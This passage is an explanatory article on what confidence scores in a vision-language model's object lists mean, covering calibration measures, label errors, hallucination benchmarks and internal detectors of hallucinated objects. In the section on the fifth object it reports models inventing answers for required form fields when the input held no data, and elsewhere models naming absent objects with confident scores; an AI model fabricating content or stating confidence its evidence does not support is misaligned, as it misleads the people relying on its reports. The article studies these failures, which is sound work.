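# When a Vision-Language Model Lists Objects with Confidence Scores: What the Numbers Mean and How Reliable They Are

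## What an object report is and how its scores can be checked

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Researchers also call it a multimodal large language model. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about charts and list what is in a picture. Suppose somebody uploads a photograph of a kitchen and asks for the top five objects, with a confidence score for each. The reply could look like this:

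| Object | Score |
|---|---|
| refrigerator | 0.98 |
| table | 0.95 |
| cup | 0.92 |
| microwave | 0.90 |
| person | 0.85 |

The photograph and the reply are invented, but the format is common. From here on, "object report" means a list like this one, of named objects, each with a score that the model wrote. It looks like the output of an image classifier, and a program that reads it will probably treat it as one, for instance by discarding every object scored below 0.90. Here that rule would delete the person. Whether the rule makes sense depends on what 0.85 means and on whether anyone has compared such scores with what was in the pictures.

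### From photograph to list

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard design from the company Zyphra. The software resizes the picture and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector (a long row of numbers). A small connector network then merges every 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector and converts it to the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors, called "visual tokens", together with the words of the request.

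Much of an image's detail is lost when it is converted to tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages these into 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a cup at the back of the kitchen may share a token with the tiles behind it.

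After that the model does what any language model does. It writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token:

$$P(y_i \mid \text{image},\ \text{request},\ y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token and $y_0, \dots, y_{i-1}$ are the tokens the model has already written. As Shapourian and colleagues write, "The VLM only generates text tokens." The same process therefore produces the word "cup" and the characters "0.92". The model has no separate part that measures how cup-like a region is and supplies the score. Since each token depends on the ones before it, the 0.92 depends partly on the earlier 0.98 and 0.95.

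### Three numbers that look alike

An image classifier works from a fixed list of classes. For each class $k$ the network computes a raw score $z_k$, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it, is typically that largest value. Take a toy classifier with three classes and raw scores of 4 for refrigerator, 2 for microwave and 1 for cup. Softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cup may stand in plain view and still get 0.042, because the refrigerator took most of a total that cannot exceed 1. No softmax over these classes could return 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92 side by side. (Some classifiers put a separate yes/no question to the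 image for each class, and their outputs are free of this limit.)

Real photographs often don't fit a format that allows only one label. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), annotators relabeled 31,250 pictures from ImageNet, the standard test collection for classifiers, which has one official label per picture. About 38% of the pictures had several correct labels, and another 4% had none.

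An object detector draws boxes and computes a score for each one. In SAM 3, for example, which Meta released in November 2025, the user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". One part of the network estimates the probability that the object is anywhere in the image. Another estimates, for each candidate box, the probability that the box matches the phrase if the object is present. The box's final score is the product of the two (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). If the presence score for "cup" is 0.9, a box with a match score of 0.8 gets 0.72, and a box around a second, half-hidden cup with a match score of 0.5 gets 0.45. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that the network often locates camouflaged objects correctly, but a low presence score suppresses the detection.

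Even a purpose-built confidence score can't be read directly as a probability. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, tested three slightly older detectors that accept any phrase as a query and score a box by how similar the image region is to the phrase. The test used 640 image-and-category pairs from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. With the query held fixed, one of the detectors, GroundingDINO, gave small objects a mean score of 0.180 and large objects 0.520. For the same box in the same picture, the mean score fell from 0.403 to 0.194 when the query changed from specific ("a dog") to generic ("an object"). At every object size, boxes were right more often than their scores implied, and the gap was widest for small objects.

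The number in an object report is a stated confidence, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The model writes it because the request asked for a number and those digits were a likely continuation of the text. Experimenters usually give the model at least a minimal definition of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, a study of text-only questions, Dai and Wang (2026) asked for an integer on a scale from "no confidence" to "absolute certainty". A casual request for "the top objects with confidence scores" doesn't define the scale.

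A fourth number is the probability the model computes for a token such as "cup" before writing it. This token probability is the closest thing in a language model to a classifier's output, but most users never see it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating it as interchangeable with the stated confidence score, because either can be good when the other is poor. If an assistant runs a detector as a tool and copies the results into its reply, the list will contain real detector scores, but it will look the same as a list of scores the model wrote itself.

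### What the 0.92 beside "cup" could mean

Suppose the model did its honest best with the request. Its 0.92 could still be an answer to any of several questions.

The score for "cup" could be the chance that there is a cup somewhere in the picture. It could also be the chance that "cup" is the right name for the object on the counter, rather than "mug", "glass" or "bowl". Or it could express how prominent the cup is. In that case, the refrigerator gets 0.98 because it fills a third of the frame, and the person gets 0.85 because they are at the edge, even though a person is clearly there.

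Google's commercial image-labelling service separates presence from prominence. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference page for the service's output, lists a score for each label and a separate "topicality" field for how relevant the label is to the image. In the page's example, the confidence that there is a tower may be the same for a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a picture with a tall building in the distance, but the label "tower" is likely to be far more relevant to the Eiffel Tower picture. An object report has one column for both, and the word "top" in the request adds to the ambiguity, because the top objects might be the most certain or the most important.

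The natural format for the rival-labels reading is a score for every option. A prompt printed in *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) gives a multimodal model a picture and a question with options A to D, and asks for a confidence from 0 to 100 in each. Exactly one option is right, so the scores must add up to 100 if they obey the rules of probability.

Adding up the scores is a quick test of which readings are possible. Scores for rival labels, of which only one can be true, should sum to 1, but scores for objects that can all be in the same kitchen need not. The five scores in the invented report sum to 4.60, so they cannot be shares of one total. They can be the chances that each object is present, in which case an average of 4.6 of the five objects should be there over many reports with these scores. Each score could also come from a separate set of rival labels that the report does not show.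 If "cup" has 0.92, then "mug", "glass", "bowl" and every other possibility must share the remaining 0.08.

Labels also overlap. Many people would call a mug a cup, and by that usage both labels could reasonably score 0.9 for the same object.

Models do not reliably follow these rules even when the question spells them out. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 160 text items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For each label they asked for the probability that it was correct and, separately, for the probability that it was not. The two answers should sum to 1, but the sums were off by 0.122 on average, and in 57 of 480 pairs both probabilities were above one half or both were below it. On the same test, Jev, a commercial model whose product is probabilities, had a smaller average error of 0.064, but its probabilities for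 the three labels, asked one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average. Jev's developer notes that the answer to a choice question is relative to the options offered, while the answer to a yes/no question is absolute. This applies to pictures too, so "Is there a cup?" and "Is this a cup, a mug or a bowl?" can properly get different probabilities for the same photograph. The experiment used no images, so the size of these errors for object reports is an open question.

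An ordinary request doesn't specify which reading to use, and the model may well mix them within a single list. Anyone who wants to check the scores has to choose one. Presence is the easiest to check, because a person can look at the photograph and mark each named object present or absent. The checks below all use that reading.

### Calibration and its error measure

Scores are calibrated if they match the rate at which the claims turn out true. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. As a formula, with $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

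$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is overconfident when its claims are correct less often than its scores imply, and underconfident when they are correct more often. Guo and colleagues found that older image classifiers were close to calibrated but newer ones were not. On a test with 100 classes of small images, the average confidence of a 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but less well calibrated, with average confidence well above its accuracy.

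Calibration is a property of a set of scores, not of a single score. Whether or not the person is in the kitchen, the outcome can't show that 0.85 was the wrong score.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort all the claims into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin, work out the average confidence and the share of claims that were correct, and take the gap between them, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the claims:

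$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of claims in bin $m$, and $n$ the number of claims overall. A perfect score is zero. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this measure with ten bins to evaluate the stated confidence of vision-language models, but on questions with one answer each, not on lists of objects.

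The kitchen report shows why one list is not enough to check the scores. Suppose all five objects are in the photograph. The table, cup and refrigerator fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.05. The microwave and person fall in the next bin down, with an average confidence of 0.875 and a gap of 0.125. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.08. A list with no mistakes therefore gets a worse ECE than many flawed ones because its scores are below 1. Over hundreds of objects, this effect averages out.

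Binning is a weak point of the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. If ten objects score 0.92 and all are present, and ten score 0.98 and nine are present, all twenty land in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The ECE is then zero, even though the objects with the higher scores were less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins and that papers rarely justify the choice. Dai and Wang add that binning has a further problem specific to stated confidence, because models write the same few round numbers and leave most bins nearly empty.

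### Two lists of a hundred objects

Most users of an object report would want its confidence scores to help them find mistakes, which ECE doesn't measure. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A tied pair counts as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) sets out, and ties are common enough in object reports for this rule to matter.

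Suppose a model names 100 objects across a batch of photographs, gives each a score of 0.90, and is right about 90 of them. All 100 claims fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0, the best possible value. But the scores don't distinguish the 90 present objects from the ten absent ones, because every object has the same score. Every comparison between a present object and an absent one is therefore a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

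Another model also names 100 objects, with two different scores. It gives 60 of them 0.95, and 57 of those are present. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.60, and 24 of those are present. Each bin is on target, since 57 out of 60 is 0.95 and 24 out of 40 is 0.60, so the ECE is again 0. For the AUROC, count pairs. There are 81 present objects and 19 absent ones, which makes 81 × 19 = 1,539 pairs:

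| | 3 absent objects at 0.95 | 16 absent objects at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 57 present objects at 0.95 | 171 ties | 912 wins |
| 24 present objects at 0.60 | 72 losses | 384 ties |

The 912 wins plus half of the 555 ties come to 1,189.5, and dividing by 1,539 gives an AUROC of about 0.77. These scores are useful for deciding which objects to check. A reviewer with time to check only 40 objects would find 16 of the 19 mistakes by checking those scored 0.60. With the all-0.90 list, the reviewer could only pick 40 at random and should expect to find four in ten of the mistakes.

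The model with the more useful scores was less accurate, getting 81 objects right while the other model got 90. A good figure for accuracy, calibration or the ability to rank is no evidence about the other two.

Scores can be calibrated on average without showing which objects are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, and *CALIBER* (2026) calls ECE potentially misleading on its own for this reason. Replacing every score in the two-level list with 0.81 keeps the ECE at 0 but lowers the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.5.

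A real model's confidence scores can also look well calibrated while doing a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL-2B photographs of food with four possible names for each dish. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however Ferdous altered the photographs. On clean photographs, the stated confidence and the token probabilities both looked well calibrated when accuracy was plotted against confidence. But the AUROC, which measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the token probabilities. Both figures need caution because the model got 99 of the 100 clean photographs right, so they rest on a single wrong answer. With strong glare added, the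 model gave 13 wrong answers and the gap was smaller, 0.69 against 0.91.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect miscalibration. If the 0.95s in the two-level list become 0.99 and the 0.60s become 0.90, the AUROC is still 0.77, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.144 and the model is badly overconfident about its weaker claims. Researchers disagree about which measure matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibrated scores, while Ferdous recommends AUROC for small models whose stated confidence hardly varies. The choice seems to depend on how the scores are used. Calibration matters to a person who reads one report and takes "0.60" at face value, but ranking is enough for a program that sends the lowest-scoring fifth of all objects to a human checker, whatever scale the scores use.

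The Brier score partly reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate correct entries from mistakes. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, counting 1 for present and 0 for absent, and lower is better. The two-level list gets 0.125, while the same list with 0.81 everywhere gets 0.154 because its scores don't separate the two. The Brier score's weakness is that it also depends on the list's accuracy. The list with 0.90 everywhere gets the best result of the three, 0.09, because it has fewer mistakes, even though its scores don't help find them.

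For most models in use, nobody publishes these figures outside the research literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results for each release but no calibration results for any, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Names, reference labels and missing objects

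These calculations all require someone to first mark each prediction as correct or incorrect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this an unsolved problem for open-ended writing, because it is unclear what counts as "the prediction" in a paragraph of prose. An object report is easier to mark because each line makes one claim that is true or false, but the task is still harder than it looks.

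The first step in checking a report is matching the model's object names to those in the reference list, which may differ, as when the model writes "fridge" and the list has "refrigerator". Kisel and colleagues tested how much the matching rule affects accuracy. When they gave the open model LLaVA-OneVision all 1,000 ImageNet class names, told it to choose one, and counted only exact matches, it scored 43.4% on the official labels. When they used a text-encoding network to map each stray answer to the class name closest in meaning, the score rose to 52.7%. When they let the model answer freely and mapped every answer that way, it scored 62.0%. They did not look at confidence scores, but accuracy differences this large directly affect ECE, so a strict matching rule can make a model look overconfident merely because it uses synonyms.

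The reference labels can also be wrong. POPE, a popular test for hallucinated objects (objects that a model reports but the image does not contain), asks yes/no questions such as whether there is a chair in the picture, and takes its answers from the COCO labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the answers for all 500 POPE photographs, with two people agreeing on each answer. Among the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, someone had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, and it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". Among the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because of things that are easy to overlook, such as people in the background or behind glass. The corrections moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth place on the test's main measure.

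Label errors also distort evaluations of confidence scores. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images and attaches a reliability score to each answer. For one of the models tested, the score's AUROC was 80.5% when the answers were graded against the original POPE labels and 89.6% when the same answers were graded against corrected labels. Of 234 answers that the system gave after a single look at the image and that were originally graded as wrong, 137 were right according to the corrected labels, and another 41 were answers to ambiguous questions. So when a model's scores seem poor at picking out its errors, some of those errors may be the annotators'.

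The largest gap is that ECE and AUROC do not account for objects the model left out, because both are computed only from the objects it named. Better labels for the named objects cannot fix this. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) separates fabrication, where a model reports something that is not there, from omission, where it misses or denies something that is. In its example, a person is holding a spoon, and the model, when asked, answers that there is no spoon. In an object report, the same failure would not show, because the spoon would just be missing from the list. The two-level list above had 81 real objects. Its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.77 whether the photographs contained 81 objects in total or 800.

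A model could therefore do well on both measures by naming only large, obvious objects, and a request for the "top" objects encourages that. Xuan and colleagues' figures on factual questions have a similar limit because they computed ECE only over the questions a model attempted. Average precision, the usual measure for detectors, does penalize missed objects. Counting the omissions in an object report requires a complete list of what each photograph contains. COCO's annotators tried to provide one, but only for 80 kinds of object, which do not include kettles.

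## How the model chooses which objects to name

A vision-language model can leave a kettle out of its list of five objects in a kitchen photograph because it doesn't have to assess every object before it starts writing. An object detector scores every candidate box and then drops the low-scoring ones. A vision-language model writes "refrigerator", then uses the photograph, the request and the word "refrigerator" to choose "table", and continues this way until the list is complete. None of these steps produces a probability that the photograph contains a kettle. The network's internal state may well hold information about the kettle, but the list will include it only if the model writes the word at one of the five steps.

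Suppose the model has named four objects and is choosing the last one. It gives "person" a probability of 0.30, "sink" 0.28 and "kettle" 0.12, and spreads the rest over other words. All three objects may be in plain view. If the software always takes the most likely word, the last name is "person". If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, as chat assistants commonly do, a second request may produce "sink" instead. The 0.12 is the chance that "kettle" comes next after those four names, so it doesn't mean that the kettle is probably absent.

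The word "top" is only part of the request, and no separate step sorts the objects, so the model's training determines which sense of "top" their order reflects.

Asking a model to list everything doesn't guarantee a complete list either. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) compared 22 models on listing all relevant instances in long videos. GPT-5 came first with an F1 score of only 30%. F1 combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of true items that were listed. Listing the objects in one photograph is much easier than listing instances in a long video.

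### The fifth object

A model asked for five objects may name five even when only four are clear. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured a similar effect in text by giving thirteen models questions that their input could not answer, such as the mood of the replies to a viral post that showed 12,400 likes but no replies. In 98% of its free-text responses, GPT-5.5 answered that there was no reply data. When the answer had to go into a required field of a JSON form (a structured format for programs), the same model invented a mood 40 times out of 40. With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time. An "insufficient evidence" option helped only the frontier models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it.

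Usman's test used no photographs, and most kitchens contain a fifth object, so the effect on object reports is probably weaker. The risk should be greatest with a sparse picture, such as a close-up of a mug on a bare table.

The names a model has already listed can influence the next one when the image doesn't make it clear. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) give an example from GPT-4V in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*. When asked whether there was a whisk to the left of the knife, the model correctly confirmed it. When asked to name the objects itself, it wrote "fork" instead, possibly because forks and knives often appear together.

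*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted the words of image descriptions by how strongly they depended on the picture. Most of the hallucinated objects were among the words that hardly depended on it, often in familiar combinations. Most of the real objects were also in this group. Guessing objects by association is often right, since a room with a refrigerator usually has a sink, and this makes the wrong guesses hard to spot.

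Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, turn this into a test. They compute the probability of each claim twice, once with the photograph and once with a blank input, and subtract the logarithms. In an invented example, if "whisk" gets 0.40 with the photograph and 0.01 without it, the difference is 3.7. If "fork" gets 0.30 with the photograph and 0.28 without it, the difference is 0.07, so the photograph contributed almost nothing. They then cut off each description at the first sentence whose average difference per token is below a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object dropped from 21.9% to 10.9%, and a standard measure of caption quality rose slightly. Part of the gain probably comes from the descriptions being shorter.

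### Counting hallucinated objects

The oldest standard measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, it compares the objects in a caption with the objects that annotators marked in the image. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) gives its two versions:

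$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

If a model writes ten reports that list five objects each, and three of those 50 objects are hallucinated, two of them in the same report, then 6% of the listed objects are hallucinated (3/50) and 20% of the reports contain at least one hallucinated object (2/10). A model can lower both percentages by naming fewer objects.

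POPE, a test made up of yes/no questions, followed in 2023. *ESC* (2026) describes its three ways of choosing absent objects to ask about. The "random" set draws them at random, the "popular" set uses the most frequent objects in the collection, and the "adversarial" set uses objects that usually accompany those in the picture. Each set has 3,000 questions. The adversarial set tests for naming by association, but the question already supplies the name. GPT-4V passed the whisk question and still wrote "fork", so a good POPE score doesn't guarantee a reliable list. *IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) lets users run their own version of the test on video, adding "spy objects" that they know are absent and checking whether the model reports them.

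Recent studies report very different hallucination rates for the same model. Han and colleagues found that 7.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's object mentions were hallucinated. For that model, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Lens Score*, found 22.3%, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found 25.1%. All three studies used COCO photographs. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, Lai, Lu and colleagues found 10.7% and Chen, Yang and colleagues found 20.8%.

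Caption length probably explains much of this. Han and colleagues' captions averaged 3.3 sentences, while Lai and colleagues asked for a detailed description and allowed up to 512 tokens. The counting rule matters as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues counted only the first mention of each object, so a real refrigerator mentioned three times counted once. A list of five top objects is closer to a short caption than to a long one, so the lower figures are the better guide. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, had the lowest rate of the six models that Chen, Yang and colleagues compared, at 15.1%.

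For large commercial models, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, report error rates on questions about whether objects exist:

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% |

The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, and its successor did worse, so newer and larger models weren't reliably better. These rates don't apply directly to ordinary photographs, because the researchers took their items from hallucination benchmarks and edited some of the images to make them harder. Their automatic scoring also agreed with human annotators on only 74% of answers.

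### Several objects at once

Chen, Ma and colleagues built the first benchmark aimed at naming several objects together, called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation). They drew red boxes around five objects in a photograph and asked the model to pick a class for each from a list of 50. Then they asked about the same objects one at a time. These are the accuracies on photographs from outside the training splits, with the five objects chosen at random:

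| Model | Five at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 30.6% | 34.9% |
| LLaVA-13B | 27.6% | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-34B | 29.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4V | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 63.5% |

The larger LLaVA models did better than the smaller ones on single objects but not on five at once. GPT-4o did equally well with one object or five, and on photographs from the training splits it did better with five (71.3% against 60.8%), so asking for several objects at once doesn't always reduce performance. GPT-4o scored 80.3% when all five objects belonged to the same class but 54.5% when all five differed, as they normally do in a top-five list.

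Earlier names in a list can strongly influence a later one. In one version of the test, the first four objects belonged to one class and the fifth to another, and the researchers supplied the right answers for the first four. The LLaVA models' accuracy on the fifth fell almost to zero, and nearly all the mistakes repeated the earlier class. The models got that object right 23% of the time when asked about it alone and 19% of the time when it came first in the list.

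In image descriptions, errors become more common further into the text. Han and colleagues checked 1,500 captions from LLaVA-1.5 and found that 4.1% of object mentions in the first sentence were hallucinated, rising to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth on. *IKOD* (2025) reports the same trend for eight models, with hallucinated objects appearing 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones.

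Hallucinations may become more common later in a caption because the image loses influence as the text grows. *NoLan* (2026) compared a model's output probabilities with and without the image and found that they became more alike at later positions, though not consistently. Another possible explanation is that models leave the hardest objects for last. Chen, Yang and colleagues suspected this and told LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with "the least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements". Its hallucinations then came much earlier. ROPE also supports this explanation, because position had minimal effect on LLaVA-13B's errors when the experimenters set the order of the objects. Much of the rise in hallucinations in ordinary captions therefore seems to come from which objects the model saves for the end.

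Chen, Yang and colleagues predicted whether an object in a caption was hallucinated using only the position of its word. The AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.72 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for token probability. If this holds for lists, scores that simply fall from one line to the next, such as 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85, would separate real objects from hallucinated ones better than chance, even if the model had not assessed any of the objects. This advantage would shrink or disappear if the request changed the order of the objects, as it did when the researchers asked for small objects first.

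### When the answer barely depends on the picture

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured directly how much answers depend on the relevant part of an image. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software picked out the key noun, a detector drew a box around the best match, and a second tool traced its outline. Zhang blurred that region heavily and compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

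$$\text{VSI} = \sum_{y} P(y \mid \text{clean image},\ \text{question})\, \ln \frac{P(y \mid \text{clean image},\ \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{blurred image},\ \text{question})}$$

Zhang counted a sample as insensitive if its Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) was below 0.05. A sample can meet this criterion even if the model's answer changes somewhat, since a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a VSI of only 0.037.

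Zhang tested six open models on POPE, on MMVP (questions about basic visual features) and on HallusionBench (which includes charts and optical illusions). Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. The same samples tended to be insensitive across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs.

The output of the models' image encoders contained information about the blur even when the blur didn't change the models' answers. Zhang tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads an encoder's output, to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. On 83 insensitive samples, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of those samples. On a comparison set of sensitive samples, the probes were right 86% to 91% of the time and the answers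 changed far more often.

The result has several limits:

- The 83 samples came from a pool of 200, and Zhang selected them because Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive on them. That nearly guarantees few changed answers for this model, though not for the other five, whose answers changed on 6% to 11%.
- The probe detects blur. It doesn't show that the encoder had identified the object, or that the information lost in the blur should have changed the answer.
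- The models do respond to the image as a whole. When Zhang blurred the entire picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of samples were insensitive, against about 42% for the region alone.

An unchanged answer can also be the right one. A blurred shape beside a pan on a stove is still probably a kettle. POPE has a more basic problem, because half of its questions are about absent objects (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*). Yet Zhang's detector drew a box for more than 97% of the POPE samples. If Zhang's sample kept the benchmark's balance, many of those boxes must have been around something else. Blurring a ladle shouldn't change a correct "no" to a question about a spoon. The 40% to 97% is therefore not the share of answers that wrongly ignored the picture.

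The link between sensitivity and errors was also uneven. Among Qwen3-VL-8B's POPE answers, the least sensitive fifth had an error rate of 10.5% and the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On MMVP the order reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive. Zhang excluded many answers from the accuracy figures because the models had produced meaningless repetition, including 141 of 500 POPE answers from Qwen3-VL-8B and 333 of 500 from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

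Zhang's most important finding for object reports is that, on POPE, a model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether its answer had depended on the relevant part of the picture. Zhang asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and the correlation between that rating and the VSI was between −0.08 and 0.05 for all six models. All of these results come from yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and Zhang did not test lists.

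### Spotting hallucinated words from inside the model

The Instruction Lens Score of Lai and colleagues is meant to distinguish words for hallucinated objects from words for real ones, based on the model's internal vectors. It uses a technique called the logit lens. At its last step, a language model multiplies its internal vector by a matrix $W_u$ to get a raw score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers, or from other positions in the text, to show which words get the highest scores there.

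The researchers applied it to the vectors for the words of the request, "Please describe the image in detail." These vectors contain information from the whole image. In a ski scene, for example, they gave more support to "people", "snow" and "ski", which were present, than to "bag", which was not. The vectors for the image patches were more prone to error. Confidence from the request's vectors separated real from hallucinated objects at least 8 AUROC points better than confidence from the patches.

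For an object word $o$, the first step is to find the strongest support among the vectors $z_j$ of the request:

$$S_{\text{cafe}}(o) = \max_j\ \text{softmax}(W_u z_j / \tau)[o]$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 10, flattens the probabilities so that no single word dominates. The method multiplies the word's flattened probability by $S_{\text{local}}$, the average similarity between the written word's vector and the image patches that support the word most. If a few patches resemble a bag but the request's vectors don't support "bag", the product stays low.

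A second part checks the word against the scene as a whole. It averages the four request vectors that support the word most into $\bar z$, measures how far $\bar z$ lies from the word's own vector $h_o$, and weights the result by the average support $\bar p$ that those four vectors give the word. The final score combines the two parts:

$$S(o) = 0.4\, S_{\text{cafe}}(o)\, S_{\text{local}}(o) + 0.6\, \bar p(o) \left(2 - \frac{\lVert h_o - \bar z \rVert}{\lVert h_o \rVert}\right)$$

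A higher score means the object is more likely to be in the image. The score isn't a probability, so anyone who uses it has to choose a cutoff.

| Model and test | Instruction Lens Score (AUROC) | Token probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO captions | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO captions | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Objects365 captions | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Objects365 captions | 0.77 | 0.65 |

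Objects365 is a collection with 365 kinds of object, compared with 80 in COCO. The method needs no extra training and adds little time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it added about 0.6 seconds to an answer that took 19.6 seconds to write.

These figures don't show how much of the score's success comes from word position, because Lai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include position as a competing predictor. This matters because Chen, Yang and colleagues found that several other detectors of this kind rely on position. One of them, SVAR, adds up the attention from a word to the image patches. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank gray image, and its performance fell to near chance when they asked for small objects first.

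The score can also underrate a real object when the model uses a synonym, for example if the request's vectors favor "cup" but the model writes "mug". When the model splits a name into several tokens, the method uses only the first. The method also needs the model's internal vectors, so a developer can run it on an open model, but a user of a commercial chat assistant can't.

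## Where the confidence number comes from inside the model

After the model writes "cup", it still has to write a confidence score. Even if the network's internal vectors contain good evidence about whether the cup is in the image, the model may not use that evidence when it writes the digits. Three processes could produce a score such as 0.92.

The confidence number could come from token probability, if the model retains the probability it computed for a word such as "kettle" and converts it into digits. A kettle in plain view would then get a low score if the model had nearly written "sink" instead.

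The confidence number could come from a separate evaluation, in which the network measures how well a word it has just written fits the picture. A model that does this can give that word a low score, because the score doesn't depend only on the signals that produced the word.

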